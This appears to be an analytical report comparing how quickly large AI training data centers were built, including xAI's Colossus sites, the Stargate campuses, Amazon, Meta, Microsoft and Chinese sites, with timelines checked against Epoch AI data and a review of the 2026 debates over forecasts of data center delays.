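Power swings appear only when many chips run the same job. The chips compute together, then pause together to exchange results. During the pause, an H100's power falls by about 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026). *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates the effect on the grid. Each H100 swings between 700 and 100 watts, and power supplies are 90% efficient:

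- (700 − 100) ÷ 0.9 = 667 watts per chip
- 667 watts × 100,000 chips = 66.7 MW

That is almost half the IT power of Colossus 1 at its start, and the swing can repeat every one to ten seconds. Grid operators must balance supply and demand, so they might not allow such a load without batteries or another way to smooth it. Meta found a way to keep power use steady without new equipment. Ardestani and colleagues report that its software gives the chips dummy calculations during the pauses, which reduces training performance by less than 3%.

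Meta also raised its chips' power limits after installation. It had planned for 960 watts per GPU, but measurements showed that 1,020 watts was safe, and the higher limit improved performance by 2–3%. The position of the GPU racks was much harder to change. Parts of the electrical system had little spare capacity, but moving the racks would have meant laying much of the optical fibre again.

Few operators publish how long a new cluster takes to become stable. If a hall needs two or three rounds of a week's burn-in and a few days of repairs, the process takes roughly three to five weeks. Testing jobs that run across several halls could add a few more weeks, and the first clusters with a new chip will probably take longest. RDP advises doing the burn-in while the company that assembled the cluster is still responsible for it, so that the buyer doesn't pay for parts that fail.

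## xAI's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

xAI had 100,000 chips running at Colossus 1 131 days after the first visible work on the site. At Colossus 2 it had 110,000 newer chips running within 233 days. These are the fastest well-documented builds of large AI clusters. xAI and its owner SpaceX quote even shorter times, most of which leave out a large part of the work.

| Stage | Company's figure | By Epoch AI's dates |
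|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first 100,000 chips | 122 days | 131 days from first site work |
| Colossus 1, second 100,000 chips | 92 days | 168 days after the first 100,000 |
| Colossus 2, first 110,000 chips | 91 days | 192–233 days from land clearing |
| Colossus 2, second 110,000 chips | 64 days | 86–210 days after the first 110,000 |

The ranges for Colossus 2 are wide because they depend on satellite images taken weeks or months apart.

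### The first 100,000 chips

Musk's figure of 122 days is close to Epoch AI's 131. According to Michigan Public (2024), he said the cluster came online over the Labor Day weekend, 31 August to 2 September 2024. Counting back 122 days gives a start between 1 and 3 May, about a week after Epoch AI's start date.

Some sources give a later start. Fortune reported that xAI selected the site only in June, and Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees energy, also dates the start of construction to June. But Pallone counts at least 16 gas turbines on the site by 12 June, which xAI could hardly have installed in under two weeks. The public learned of the project on 5 June, when Greater Memphis Chamber's *VELOCITY MEETS POTENCY* (2024) announced it with several approvals still pending.

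Other sources point to an earlier start. xAI's *Why we chose Memphis* says the company arrived in the city in March 2024, which would mean that choosing the site and building the cluster took five to six months. Infrastructure Research's *The Factory That Changed Everything* counts from December 2023, when a company called Phoenix LLC bought the factory, and concludes that xAI had been building for six months by June. But the purchase doesn't show that construction had begun, and Epoch AI found no site work before late April.

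Training began in July, according to Wccftech's *Elon’s ‘Colossus’ Supercomputer Built With 100K H100 NVIDIA GPUs Goes Online*, well before all the chips were available.

| Date | Event | Days since first site work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | New road on the site | 0 | Epoch AI |
| 5 June | Public announcement | 42 | Greater Memphis Chamber |
| 12 June | At least 16 gas turbines in place | 49 | Pallone |
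| 9 July | Utility's vote on raising the supply from 8 to 50 MW | 76 | Infrastructure Research |
| July | Training begins | 68–98 | Wccftech |
| 11 August | 25,000 chips | 109 | Epoch AI |
| 2 September | 100,000 chips | 131 | Epoch AI |
| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 chips | 299 | Epoch AI |

It is less certain that all 100,000 chips could run at once in early September. TechRadar quoted doubts at the time about how many were online. The turbines that Pallone counts could generate 105 MW, and the utility could supply another 50 MW. If the facility used 1.4 times as much power as its IT equipment, that leaves about 111 MW for computing, enough for roughly 80,000 H100s. xAI had almost 12 weeks after 12 June to bring in more turbines, so this estimate doesn't disprove Musk's claim. Even if the last 20,000 chips started a month late, the build would have taken less than half as long as Abilene's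 first building.

### Doubling the cluster took longer than 92 days

In xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company says it doubled Colossus 1 to 200,000 chips in 92 days. The same page has a timeline of 276 days from groundbreaking in May 2024 to full scale in February 2025. These figures are consistent only if xAI did not start counting the 92 days straight away:

- 276 − 122 = 154 days between the first 100,000 chips and the full 200,000
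- 154 − 92 = 62 days that neither build time includes

Epoch AI's dates put the gap between the two stages at 168 days, two weeks longer than xAI's timeline implies. xAI has not said what happened in the two months or more that its 92-day figure leaves out. It may have been waiting for chips. According to Fortune, Musk expected in September 2024 to double the cluster within months once he could get 50,000 of Nvidia's newer H200s. If the 92 days began when those chips started to arrive, they cover only installation. A reasonable planning estimate for adding another 100,000 chips is about five and a half months, longer than the first 100,000 took.

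### What happened in 19 days

According to an Nvidia release reprinted by TechPowerUp, 19 days passed between the first rack and the start of training. Tom's Hardware took this as the time needed to set up the whole supercomputer, which the dates don't support, and compared it with the four years that Nvidia's Jensen Huang said such projects can take.

If training began in July, the first rack arrived between 12 June and 12 July. Epoch AI estimates that about 25,000 chips were running on 11 August, so the first job probably used no more than a quarter of the eventual cluster. Going from the first rack to 100,000 chips took 52 to 82 days, which is still very fast and is the more useful figure for planning. R&D World reports that the work included fixing mismatched firmware and faulty cables.

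### When the clocks for Colossus 2 started

In its June 2026 prospectus, SpaceX gives the times of 91 and 64 days but no start date for either. The 91 days can't have started with land clearing, which Epoch AI dates to 28 February 2025. If they had, the first cluster would have been running by 30 May, more than three months before xAI had connected its turbines.

Satellite images suggest that xAI finished that work between 8 September and 19 October, so the first cluster probably came online in that period. The 91 days would then have started between 9 June and 20 July, 101 to 142 days after xAI began working on the site. The 91 days may cover installing equipment in a prepared building, but SpaceX doesn't say so.

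SpaceX describes the 91 days as "even faster" than Colossus 1. Counted from the first site work, Colossus 2 took longer, at 192 to 233 days compared with 131 for Colossus 1, but it started with almost three times the computing power, about 278,000 H100-equivalents. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites a SemiAnalysis figure of six months to reach 200 MW. That fits the image from early September, when xAI had enough chillers for 200 MW but apparently not enough power.

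The 64 days for the second cluster are harder to test. If SpaceX counted from the day the first cluster started, the second was online by 22 December 2025 at the latest. But Epoch AI's images from mid-January 2026 still showed unfinished cooling equipment, and Epoch credited the site with only one cluster then. It counts the second from 6 April. If the 64 days ended between those two dates, they began between 10 November and 1 February, at least three weeks after the first cluster started. xAI built much of the new cooling equipment between October and January, so the 64 days probably leave out some of that work too.

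SpaceX compares its build times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100 MW data center. That benchmark is for construction on open land, while xAI put the first clusters at both sites in existing buildings.

### From 239 MW to 1.2 GW

| Date | Months since land clearing | IT power according to Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 8 | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | 13 | 490 MW |
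| 15 June 2026 | 15½ | 946 MW |
| Late November 2026 | 21 at most | 1,246 MW |

Colossus 2's growth after it began operating is more impressive than its start. It reached 946 MW in about the time Abilene's first building took to reach 103 MW.

The June figure is uncertain. SpaceX's prospectus of 3 June still describes the expansion by another 220,000 chips and more than 400 MW as a future step. Epoch AI counted it as complete twelve days later because the site had enough cooling and turbines to support it. That doesn't prove the chips were running, so the true date may be somewhat later.

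The prospectus also undercuts Musk's January claim that Colossus 2 was already a gigawatt-scale cluster. SpaceX lists two completed clusters at Colossus 2, of 210 and 220 MW, and gives a total of about 1 GW for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

The latest figures suggest that Colossus 2 kept growing through the summer. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) puts the company's total at 1.7 GW at the end of September. SpaceX calculates this by multiplying the number of installed chips by their rated power, excluding cooling. Subtracting Epoch AI's 340 MW for Colossus 1 leaves up to 1.36 GW for Colossus 2, if SpaceX has no other large sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. By the end of that month, Epoch AI had raised its estimate to 1,246 MW and 1.475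 million H100-equivalents, making the site the largest in its data by both measures. The added capacity was probably installed some time before Epoch AI recorded it.

SpaceX is also putting up new buildings quickly. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report that the company finished a building called Minihard in about five months. They expect a site called Gun Range, just across the state line in Mississippi, to take about four months. Musk said Gun Range would start operating by the end of November and a converted warehouse called Spam in December, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026). Together the two sites are to hold about 420,000 chips.

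If these times are right, SpaceX no longer depends on old buildings for its speed. But Knuhtsen and colleagues write that SpaceX often finds power only after construction has begun. They count more than 9 GW of planned data centers and just over 8 GW of power to run them.

### Why xAI was fast, and what others could copy

Reusing a building saved the most time at Colossus 1. Musk said in NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals ‘why Memphis’ for xAI supercomputer* that suppliers had quoted 18 to 24 months for a data center, so xAI looked for a vacant factory in good condition. The one in Memphis was already zoned for xAI's use. Any company can do the same if it finds a large enough building with a way to get power. Such buildings are scarce, and a company that insists on a particular region may not find one.

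xAI also had access to chips. Musk's diversion of 12,000 H100s from Tesla helped, but that was only 12% of the first cluster, so most of the chips must have come from other orders. A company without chips on order can't copy this part. The first racks reached Colossus 1 roughly 50 to 80 days after site work began, and an order takes six to nine months to arrive. To keep xAI's schedule, a new buyer would have to order chips three to seven months before starting work on the site. That means committing billions of dollars, possibly before it has a building.

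xAI did several steps at once that other companies do in sequence. It began site work before the public announcement and had turbines in place before the utility voted on its power supply. It was training on the first chips while it installed the rest. The permanent substation came the following spring. Other builders can overlap their steps in this way if they can afford to lose the money when an approval fails.

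The number of approvals also depends partly on the builder's choices. ProPublica reported that xAI did not ask for tax incentives and so avoided the government review that comes with them. For a cluster worth billions, it may be reasonable to give up a tax break to save several months.

Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* describes a standard block of liquid-cooled racks that xAI could install repeatedly. Nvidia designed the site with help from Dell and Supermicro, according to Capacity Media's *Musk to double xAI’s Colossus cluster to 200K GPUs*. Anyone can buy the standard racks, but a smaller customer is unlikely to get as much of Nvidia's attention.

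Having one decision-maker probably helped, though it is hard to say by how much. Musk could move chips between his companies and buy batteries from Tesla, and xAI was the developer, chip owner and user. Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI divide those roles at Abilene and have to agree on designs, contracts and handover dates. A company can copy some of this by giving one executive authority over the site, the chips and the budget, but few executives have Musk's degree of control. SpaceX expected him to hold about 82% of the votes after its share offering.

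SpaceX's tolerance of legal risk is the hardest part of its approach to recommend. The company ran turbines without air permits and allegedly began earthworks at three Mississippi sites before the state's stormwater permit covered them. ServerNews reports that regulators are seeking a penalty of about $6.1 million. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* puts SpaceX's computing contract with Anthropic at $1.25 billion a month, which would cover the penalty in about three and a half hours. The larger risk, as with the turbines, is a court order to stop using the equipment, which a builder with less money or political support might not survive.

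### What the speed cost

Construction seems to have been cheap. According to Morningstar, an early draft of SpaceX's prospectus put the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. SpaceX deleted the figure, and it is unclear whether the figure included the turbines and batteries. At that rate, 430 MW would cost about $1.2 billion, or 6% of the $18.6 billion that Epoch AI estimates the site had cost by April 2026. Most of that total presumably went on chips. Doubling the construction cost to finish sooner would have raised the total by only about 6%, probably less than the cost of leaving the chips idle for a few months.

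xAI did have to redo some of the work. At Colossus 1 it first installed air-cooled chillers, then replaced all of them with cooling towers by February 2026. During the change, in the autumn of 2025, a new substation was also still unconnected. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster's usable computing power fell by about a quarter for seven weeks.

Labor costs more when the schedule is this tight. In October 2026 SpaceX offered its employees 20% extra pay for six-week assignments at the Memphis and Southaven sites, EconoTimes reports. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that SpaceX is also trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to house construction workers and partly to settle complaints about noise.

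## The Stargate sites and other gigawatt campuses

xAI started both of its Memphis clusters in existing buildings. Other companies with gigawatt plans mostly start on open land and take longer. Across nine large sites now in operation, including Colossus 2, the median time from land clearing to first operation is 17 months. Three of them have reached 1 GW of facility power, after 16 to 29 months. Most of the gigawatt campuses still under construction will probably need about three years.

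### Abilene, building by building

Crusoe began clearing land at Abilene on 31 May 2024, almost eight months before OpenAI announced Stargate. Epoch AI dates the eight buildings as follows.

| Buildings | Running by | Months since land clearing | Total IT power | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 September 2025 | 16 | 103 MW | Satellite image, Crusoe's announcement |
| 2 | 24 December 2025 | 19 | 206 MW | State filing, satellite images |
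| 3–4 | 23 May 2026 | 24 | 412 MW | Estimate |
| 5–6 | 10 September 2026 | 27 | 618 MW | Oracle's earnings call |
| 7–8 | 1 November 2026 | 29 | 824 MW | Estimate |

Crusoe's output per month almost tripled because it worked on six buildings at once instead of two, though each building took about as long as before. Crusoe started on Buildings 3 to 8 in March 2025, and the three pairs took about 14, 18 and 20 months, compared with 16 and 19 months for the first two buildings.

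The first two buildings could use a substation that the site already had from 2022. It was expanded in 2024 to supply 200 MW, which Epoch AI considers enough for both. With cooling and losses, though, they could draw up to 288 MW, so they may also have needed some of the gas turbines next to Building 2. The other six buildings depended on a new 1 GW substation, which looked nearly complete in January 2026. Building 6 still had no chillers in late March, so fit-out probably delayed the later buildings more than the substation did.

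Crusoe had planned to finish the last six buildings in mid-2026, but signs of delay had appeared by March. A state filing had Building 4 due by then, and it looked finished from above, but few cars were parked beside it. Epoch AI estimates that it started running two months later. By Epoch AI's dates, only two of the six buildings were running at the end of June. The last two started about four months after the target.

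The date for the last two buildings may be slightly early. In March 2026, Building 8 looked about as far along as Building 3 had in September 2025. Epoch AI then expected Building 3 to start in April, seven months after September, so it allowed Building 8 seven more months too. With the revised date for Building 3, the same reasoning gives a start date of about 18 November for Building 8. In September, Oracle gave no date for either building.

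Epoch AI added the fifth and sixth buildings to its data only on 28 October, seven weeks after Oracle's statement, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

### The expansion that OpenAI gave up

OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 GW. In March 2026, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a 600 MW expansion because financing talks had dragged on and OpenAI's needs had changed. This may be the same project as the planned 900 MW increase, since 600 MW of IT power would need about 840 MW of facility power.

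Oracle called the reports "false and incorrect", according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). Oracle said two buildings were fully operational, the rest of the campus was on schedule, and it had finished leasing another 4.5 GW for OpenAI. These statements don't contradict the claim about the expansion. One of the Bloomberg reporters then clarified that the companies would not sign the expansion lease, but their 4.5 GW agreement was still on track. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had decided to put the capacity at other sites.

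Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe to use the adjacent site. In its June 2026 data, Epoch AI expected half of that site's computing power by September 2027 and the rest by November, 22 to 24 months after the first recorded work. OpenAI's Michigan campus, where work began a month later, is due to be finished in the fourth quarter of 2028. OpenAI may have lost up to a year by moving the capacity. But the Michigan date is much less precise, and the first building there could start operating well before the last.

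### Five Stargate sites still under construction

In September 2025, OpenAI and its partners named five more American sites, which brought Stargate's planned capacity to nearly 7 GW, according to Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate*. By April 2026, Stargate had seven sites with a total planned capacity of more than 9 GW, and only Abilene was operating. The table leaves out Abilene and the New Mexico campus.

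| Site | Planned facility power | First recorded site work | Progress in early 2026 | Full operation, Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | August 2025 | Steel on three buildings, roofing on the first (April) | November 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | September 2025 | Steel and roofing on the first building (March) | End of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | December 2025 | Foundations (March) | Late 2028 |
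| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | January 2026 | Foundations (February) | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | October 2025 | Some cleared land (February) | Unknown |

Shackelford has the most detailed schedule. Vantage, the developer, promised to hand over the first of ten buildings in late 2026, but a state filing lists 15 February 2027 as the end of construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months for installation and commissioning, which puts the start of operations in August 2027, 24 months after land clearing. A month before publishing that estimate, Epoch AI expected operations to start in January 2027.

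Oracle may need less than six months. Abilene went from its first racks to a working building in three to four months. If Vantage keeps its promise and Oracle works at that pace, the first building could start operating in the spring of 2027.

SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, is developing the Milam site, which Construction Dive describes as a "fast-build" project. The first steel went up three to six months after land clearing, which is no faster than at Abilene. According to state filings, the first building was due by October 2026.

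Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* bases its date for the whole Milam campus largely on how long earlier campuses took, so a planner can learn little about the site itself from that date. Earlier campuses took a median of 2 to 2.5 years to go from land clearing to 1 GW, which would mean about January 2028 for Milam. The estimate adds a year to this, mainly because delays are more likely than early completion.

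The Michigan and Wisconsin campuses will use grid power. The utility DTE Energy is to supply all of the electricity for the campus in Saline Township, Michigan, with a battery system that the project pays for. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, Vantage plans to get 70% of its electricity from solar, wind and batteries. Unlike the New Mexico site, neither campus depends on a new gas plant, but each depends on its utility's schedule.

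Construction Dive reported in 2025 that SoftBank and OpenAI had broken ground in Lordstown, but a satellite image from February 2026 showed no large data center under construction there. The site is mainly a factory for AI servers and data center equipment. OpenAI had said that Milam and Lordstown could together reach 1.5 GW by 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Milam will reach 1.2 GW at the end of 2028 and gives no date for Lordstown, where there is now a ban on future data centers.

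OpenAI has kept adding capacity to its plans. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that the company has leased a single campus larger than all seven Stargate sites combined. This is probably the Ohio campus whose lease payments Nvidia guaranteed.

### Amazon's campus in New Carlisle

Amazon started clearing land for its Indiana campus, which Anthropic uses, on 9 February 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, seven buildings were running by 23 June 2025, about 16 months later.

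| Buildings | Running by | Months since land clearing | Total IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 23 June 2025 | 16 | 398 MW |
| 8–11 | 23 December 2025 | 22 | 626 MW |
| 12–16 | 23 March 2026 | 25 | 910 MW |
| 17–18 | 19 October 2026 | 32 | 1,037 MW |
| 19–32 | March 2028 (projected) | 49 | 1,925 MW |

After 16 months, New Carlisle had almost four times the IT power that Abilene had at the same age. It had only about 2.4 times the computing power, because Trainium2 chips provide less computing power per megawatt than Nvidia's B200. Amazon's buildings are small, at about 57 MW each, which makes it easier to bring them online in groups.

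These dates are less certain than Abilene's. Amazon cools its halls directly with air, so analysts can't rely on counting chillers. Epoch AI chose the June date because all seven roofs had been complete for more than five months. The first confirmation came in October 2025, when the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana. The site therefore took at most 20 months to begin operating, and possibly as few as 16.

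The campus probably passed 1 GW of facility power in March 2026, because 910 MW of IT power comes to 1,092 MW if the ratio of total power to IT power is 1.2. Air cooling may use less electricity than that, and if the ratio were below 1.1, the campus would not have reached 1 GW until October.

Epoch AI's record also contains conflicting evidence about the last 14 buildings. Epoch AI projects March 2028 by adding 22 months to May 2026, when it says some foundations were visible. But its 3 June entry describes bare land with no foundations. If the June entry is right, March 2028 is probably a little early.

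### Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion

Meta's Prometheus campus is a mixture of ordinary buildings, leased halls and tents. It began in 2017 as a conventional data center, and Meta repurposed it in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI measures the lead time from April 2022, when Meta cleared land for the first two buildings in Epoch's count. Building 1 was running by October 2025, 42 months later. Meta was not trying to build an AI cluster for most of that time, so the figure is a poor guide to how long a new one would take.

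In August 2026 the company RAAD filmed one group of six tents with an infrared camera on a drone. The roof vents were hot on four tents and cool on two. At the power plant next door, about 139 of 200 MW of turbine capacity (69%) was operating, which is consistent with four of the six tents running. Heat and power measurements like these are much stronger evidence that a site is in use than a picture of a finished roof.

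In late November, Epoch AI listed Prometheus at 676 MW of IT power. That total includes the other two tents and six more to the north, whose start date comes from the gas plants' published schedules. With a ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.2, the campus should pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2027, when Vantage is due to finish the third of three leased buildings.

Hyperion, in Holly Ridge, Louisiana, is a new campus, so its dates are easier to interpret. Meta began clearing the land on 20 December 2024. By April 2026 two buildings had roofs and much of their cooling, and the grid equipment for a 1.8 GW load was due to enter service on 1 December 2026. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* nevertheless puts first operation at 1 January 2028, 36 months after land clearing, based on a Meta blog post.

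That date covers the whole first phase of 1,632 MW of IT power. The first building could start running much earlier, because its roof was complete in April 2026 and the grid should no longer be delaying it. It could plausibly start in the first half of 2027, though this is a guess based on the state of the buildings.

Meta now plans a much larger campus, with more than $50 billion of investment and 5 GW of IT capacity, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. As of September 2026, Epoch AI had found no concrete evidence that Meta would build all 5 GW at Holly Ridge.

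### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft's two Fairwater sites took about twice as long as Abilene to start running. The developer QTS built the halls in Fayetteville, near Atlanta, and Microsoft is the tenant. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* says land clearing began in April 2023 and the first two buildings started running in October 2025, 30 months later. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) also gives October. Two more buildings were running by June 2026, bringing the total to 636 MW of IT power.

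The first building in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, took 33 months from the start of land clearing to the start-up of equipment. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* found that clearing had begun in July 2023. Microsoft (2026) says it announced the facility in May 2024, ten months later, brought equipment online in April 2026 and completed construction in June, "ahead of schedule". Measured from the announcement, start-up took only 23 months.

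Size explains part of the difference from Abilene. The first Wisconsin building has 369 MW of IT power, more than three Abilene buildings combined. Abilene took 24 months to pass that level, so by this measure Microsoft was nine months slower rather than 17.

Changes of plan have slowed the later phases in Wisconsin. Microsoft prepared land for one layout, but by May 2026 it had regraded the land for a new design with nine buildings. Epoch AI expects those buildings to be finished in May 2028, assuming construction takes two years. The site would then pass 1 GW, 58 months after land clearing began, and reach 2,263 MW of IT power, the largest planned total in Epoch AI's data.

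Microsoft may not need a gigawatt at one site. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that lets the Fairwater sites work on the same training job. Together, the two sites had 1,005 MW of IT power by June 2026, or about 1.2 GW with cooling and losses. Epoch AI cautions that companies have so far demonstrated training across several campuses only below frontier scale. If such training works at frontier scale, a company could combine several smaller grid connections instead of waiting for one large one.

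### A large campus in Inner Mongolia

Chinese companies seem to build individual data center buildings about as quickly as American ones. VNET, a data center company, began clearing land in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, in March 2024. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the first building began operating 15 months later, in July 2025, and that four were running by December. The user may be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but Epoch AI labels this speculative.

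Epoch AI assumes three months from a finished structure to operation at Ulanqab, instead of the 150 days it usually assumes for the American sites. With 150 days, the first building would have taken about 17 months instead of 15.

Two other Chinese sites took a similar amount of time. Based on Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* and *Huawei Horinger*, Alibaba's site in Zhangbei took about 17 months to start operating and Huawei's campus in Horinger took 20. At Horinger, analysts could tell that cooling fans were running because moving blades leave coloured traces in satellite images.

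The Chinese sites are much smaller. Ulanqab's first building has 38 MW of IT power, and the campus had 221 MW in October 2026. VNET is taking about two years to build each of the next buildings, and Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 700 MW in late 2027. The chips are also less energy-efficient. Ulanqab has about 560 H100-equivalents per megawatt, less than half the figure for Abilene's first buildings. Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. To match an American campus with these chips, a Chinese company would need more than twice the electricity and probably more buildings.

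### How the sites compare

The table counts months from land clearing, using Epoch AI's dates. An "E" marks an estimate of a past date and a "P" a projection. A company statement or local reporting supports each date without a letter. Facility power is IT power times 1.2 for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and times 1.4 for the others.

| Site | Land clearing | Months to first operation | IT power at first operation | Months to 1 GW of facility power |
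|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 8 (E) | 239 MW | 16 (E) |
| Ulanqab | March 2024 | 15 (E) | 38 MW | none projected |
| Abilene | May 2024 | 16 | 103 MW | 29 (E) |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 16 (E) | 398 MW | 25 (E) |
| Zhangbei | May 2024 | 17 (E) | 85 MW | none projected |
| Horinger | October 2023 | 20 (E) | 42 MW | none projected |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | 30 | 321 MW | none projected |
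| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | 33 | 369 MW | 58 (P) |
| Prometheus | April 2022 | 42 (E) | 76 MW | 63 (P) |
| Shackelford | August 2025 | 24 (P) | 140 MW | 32 (P) |
| Hyperion | December 2024 | 36 (P) | 1,632 MW | 36 (P) |
| Port Washington | January 2026 | no date | – | 33–36 (P) |
| Saline Township | December 2025 | no date | – | 34–37 (P) |
| New Mexico | October 2025 | no date | – | 36–39 (P) |
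| Milam | September 2025 | no date | – | 39 (P) |
| Lordstown | October 2025 | no date | – | none projected |

The nine sites in operation took a median of 17 months to reach first operation, with a range of 8 to 42 months. Without the Chinese sites, the median rises to 23 months. That median could easily shift by half a year when another campus opens, because there are only six American sites and a large gap between the three fastest and the three slowest.

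The median time to 1 GW across all 11 campuses is about three years, including projections for those that haven't reached it yet, with a range of 16 to 63 months. The median for the three sites that have reached 1 GW is 25 months, which is too optimistic for a new project because it leaves out the slower campuses. Three years is the better default for a planner without more specific information about a site, but two years is realistic for a builder that already has power, chips and a tested design.

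Epoch AI acknowledges that a campus may also have passed 1 GW some weeks before the listed date, because it raises its figures only when a new image or document appears. A few weeks matter little for Milam or Saline Township, where the projections could be wrong by many months, but they matter more for Colossus 2, whose figure rose from 686 MW to about 1.3 GW in a single step.

### The largest site doubles every seven months

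In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. It calculated this by fitting an exponential curve to ten record-holders. When it randomly varied their sizes and dates within the likely errors, most results fell between factors of 2.3 and 5.1 a year, or a doubling every 5 to 10 months.

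Epoch AI has since revised some of those records. In June it credited Prometheus with about 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May 2026, and it now puts the figure for that month at 419,000. The trend survives the revision. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents on 2 September 2024, and Colossus 2 had 1.475 million in late November 2026:

- 1,475,000 ÷ 100,000 = 14.75, or 3.9 doublings
- 26.7 months ÷ 3.9 = 6.9 months per doubling

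The record for power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months. The rest of the growth in computing comes from chips that perform more computation per megawatt.

The trend comes mainly from companies building more at once, rather than building faster. Abilene and New Carlisle took about as long to start as the smaller Chinese sites. The record also often moved to a different campus whose owner had started a year or two earlier.

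The growth may slow soon. Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then expected growth to return to the trend when Hyperion and a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, open. In October it cut its projection for Cedar Rapids by more than a third, so the return now depends mostly on Hyperion. The power trend looks harder to sustain, because it would require a site with more than 4 GW of IT power by May 2028, almost twice what Microsoft plans in Wisconsin.

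If the computing trend continued, a new project would fall behind during construction. Suppose a company cleared land in December 2026 for a copy of Colossus 2 and took 29 months to build it, as Crusoe did at Abilene. By then, the computing power of the largest site would have doubled about four times, and the finished campus would have roughly 6% as much.

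## Judging whether a promised date will hold

In September 2025, 168 data center projects totaling 11 GW were due to start operating by the following June. Only half of that capacity started on time, according to SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*. But projects missing from the original list made up most of the difference, and about 10 GW started in all. The industry's total can therefore come close to a forecast even if half the capacity on the list is late. Much of the 2026 dispute about delays comes from confusing total capacity started with the share of listed capacity that started on time.

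### Three counts of the delays in 2026

In February 2026, Sightline Climate (2026) estimated that 30–50% of the data center capacity due that year was unlikely to start before the year ended. The sample covered 16 GW in about 140 projects worldwide, each larger than 50 MW. Some news reports, including *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026), gave the range as a share of projects instead. The two shares can differ a lot, since a 1 GW campus is one project but has as much capacity as twenty 50 MW sites.

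Sightline's main evidence was that up to 11 of the 16 GW showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*. Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. Even the upper end of Sightline's range was fairly generous, because it still required at least 3 GW of those projects to start operating in 2026.

The record for 2025 was somewhat better. Of 110 projects due that year, 26% were late, and developers quietly moved the dates of another 10%, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). If the two groups don't overlap, about 40 projects missed their original dates. Sightline's Olivia Wang says in Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* that companies probably planned those projects two or three years earlier, before the current shortages of labor and equipment.

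In April, SynMax used satellite images to predict that almost 40% of American projects were at risk of falling behind schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. Tom's Hardware gives the predicted delay as more than three months.

In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis replied that such counts include projects nobody should have expected in 2026. The developer of Data City, a planned 5 GW campus, had promised 300 MW that year, but satellite images show no work on the site. In June 2025, APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus in Texas with a first phase due in early 2026, but it was still looking for a developer and customers. SemiAnalysis expects projects like these in 2028 or later. Over six months, it had changed its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 by about 1% for sites the largest cloud companies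 build themselves and by less than 5% for leased sites.

The 1% is weaker evidence than it sounds because it measures how much SemiAnalysis changed its own forecast. It would be just as small if the forecast had been wrong all along. SemiAnalysis also says it correctly predicted that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026, but that figure matches CoreWeave's own guidance, and the year was only half over when SemiAnalysis said this.

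| | Sample | What counts as a delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate, February | Projects over 50 MW due in 2026, worldwide | Not running by the end of the year | 30–50% of capacity |
| SynMax, April | American projects | More than three months late | Almost 40% of projects at risk |
| SemiAnalysis, June | North American sites it considers likely | A change in its own year-end forecast | About 1% (self-built), under 5% (leased) |

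SemiAnalysis also disputes Sightline's figure of 5 GW under construction, saying the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than that. It doesn't say whether its own count, like Sightline's, includes only capacity due in 2026.

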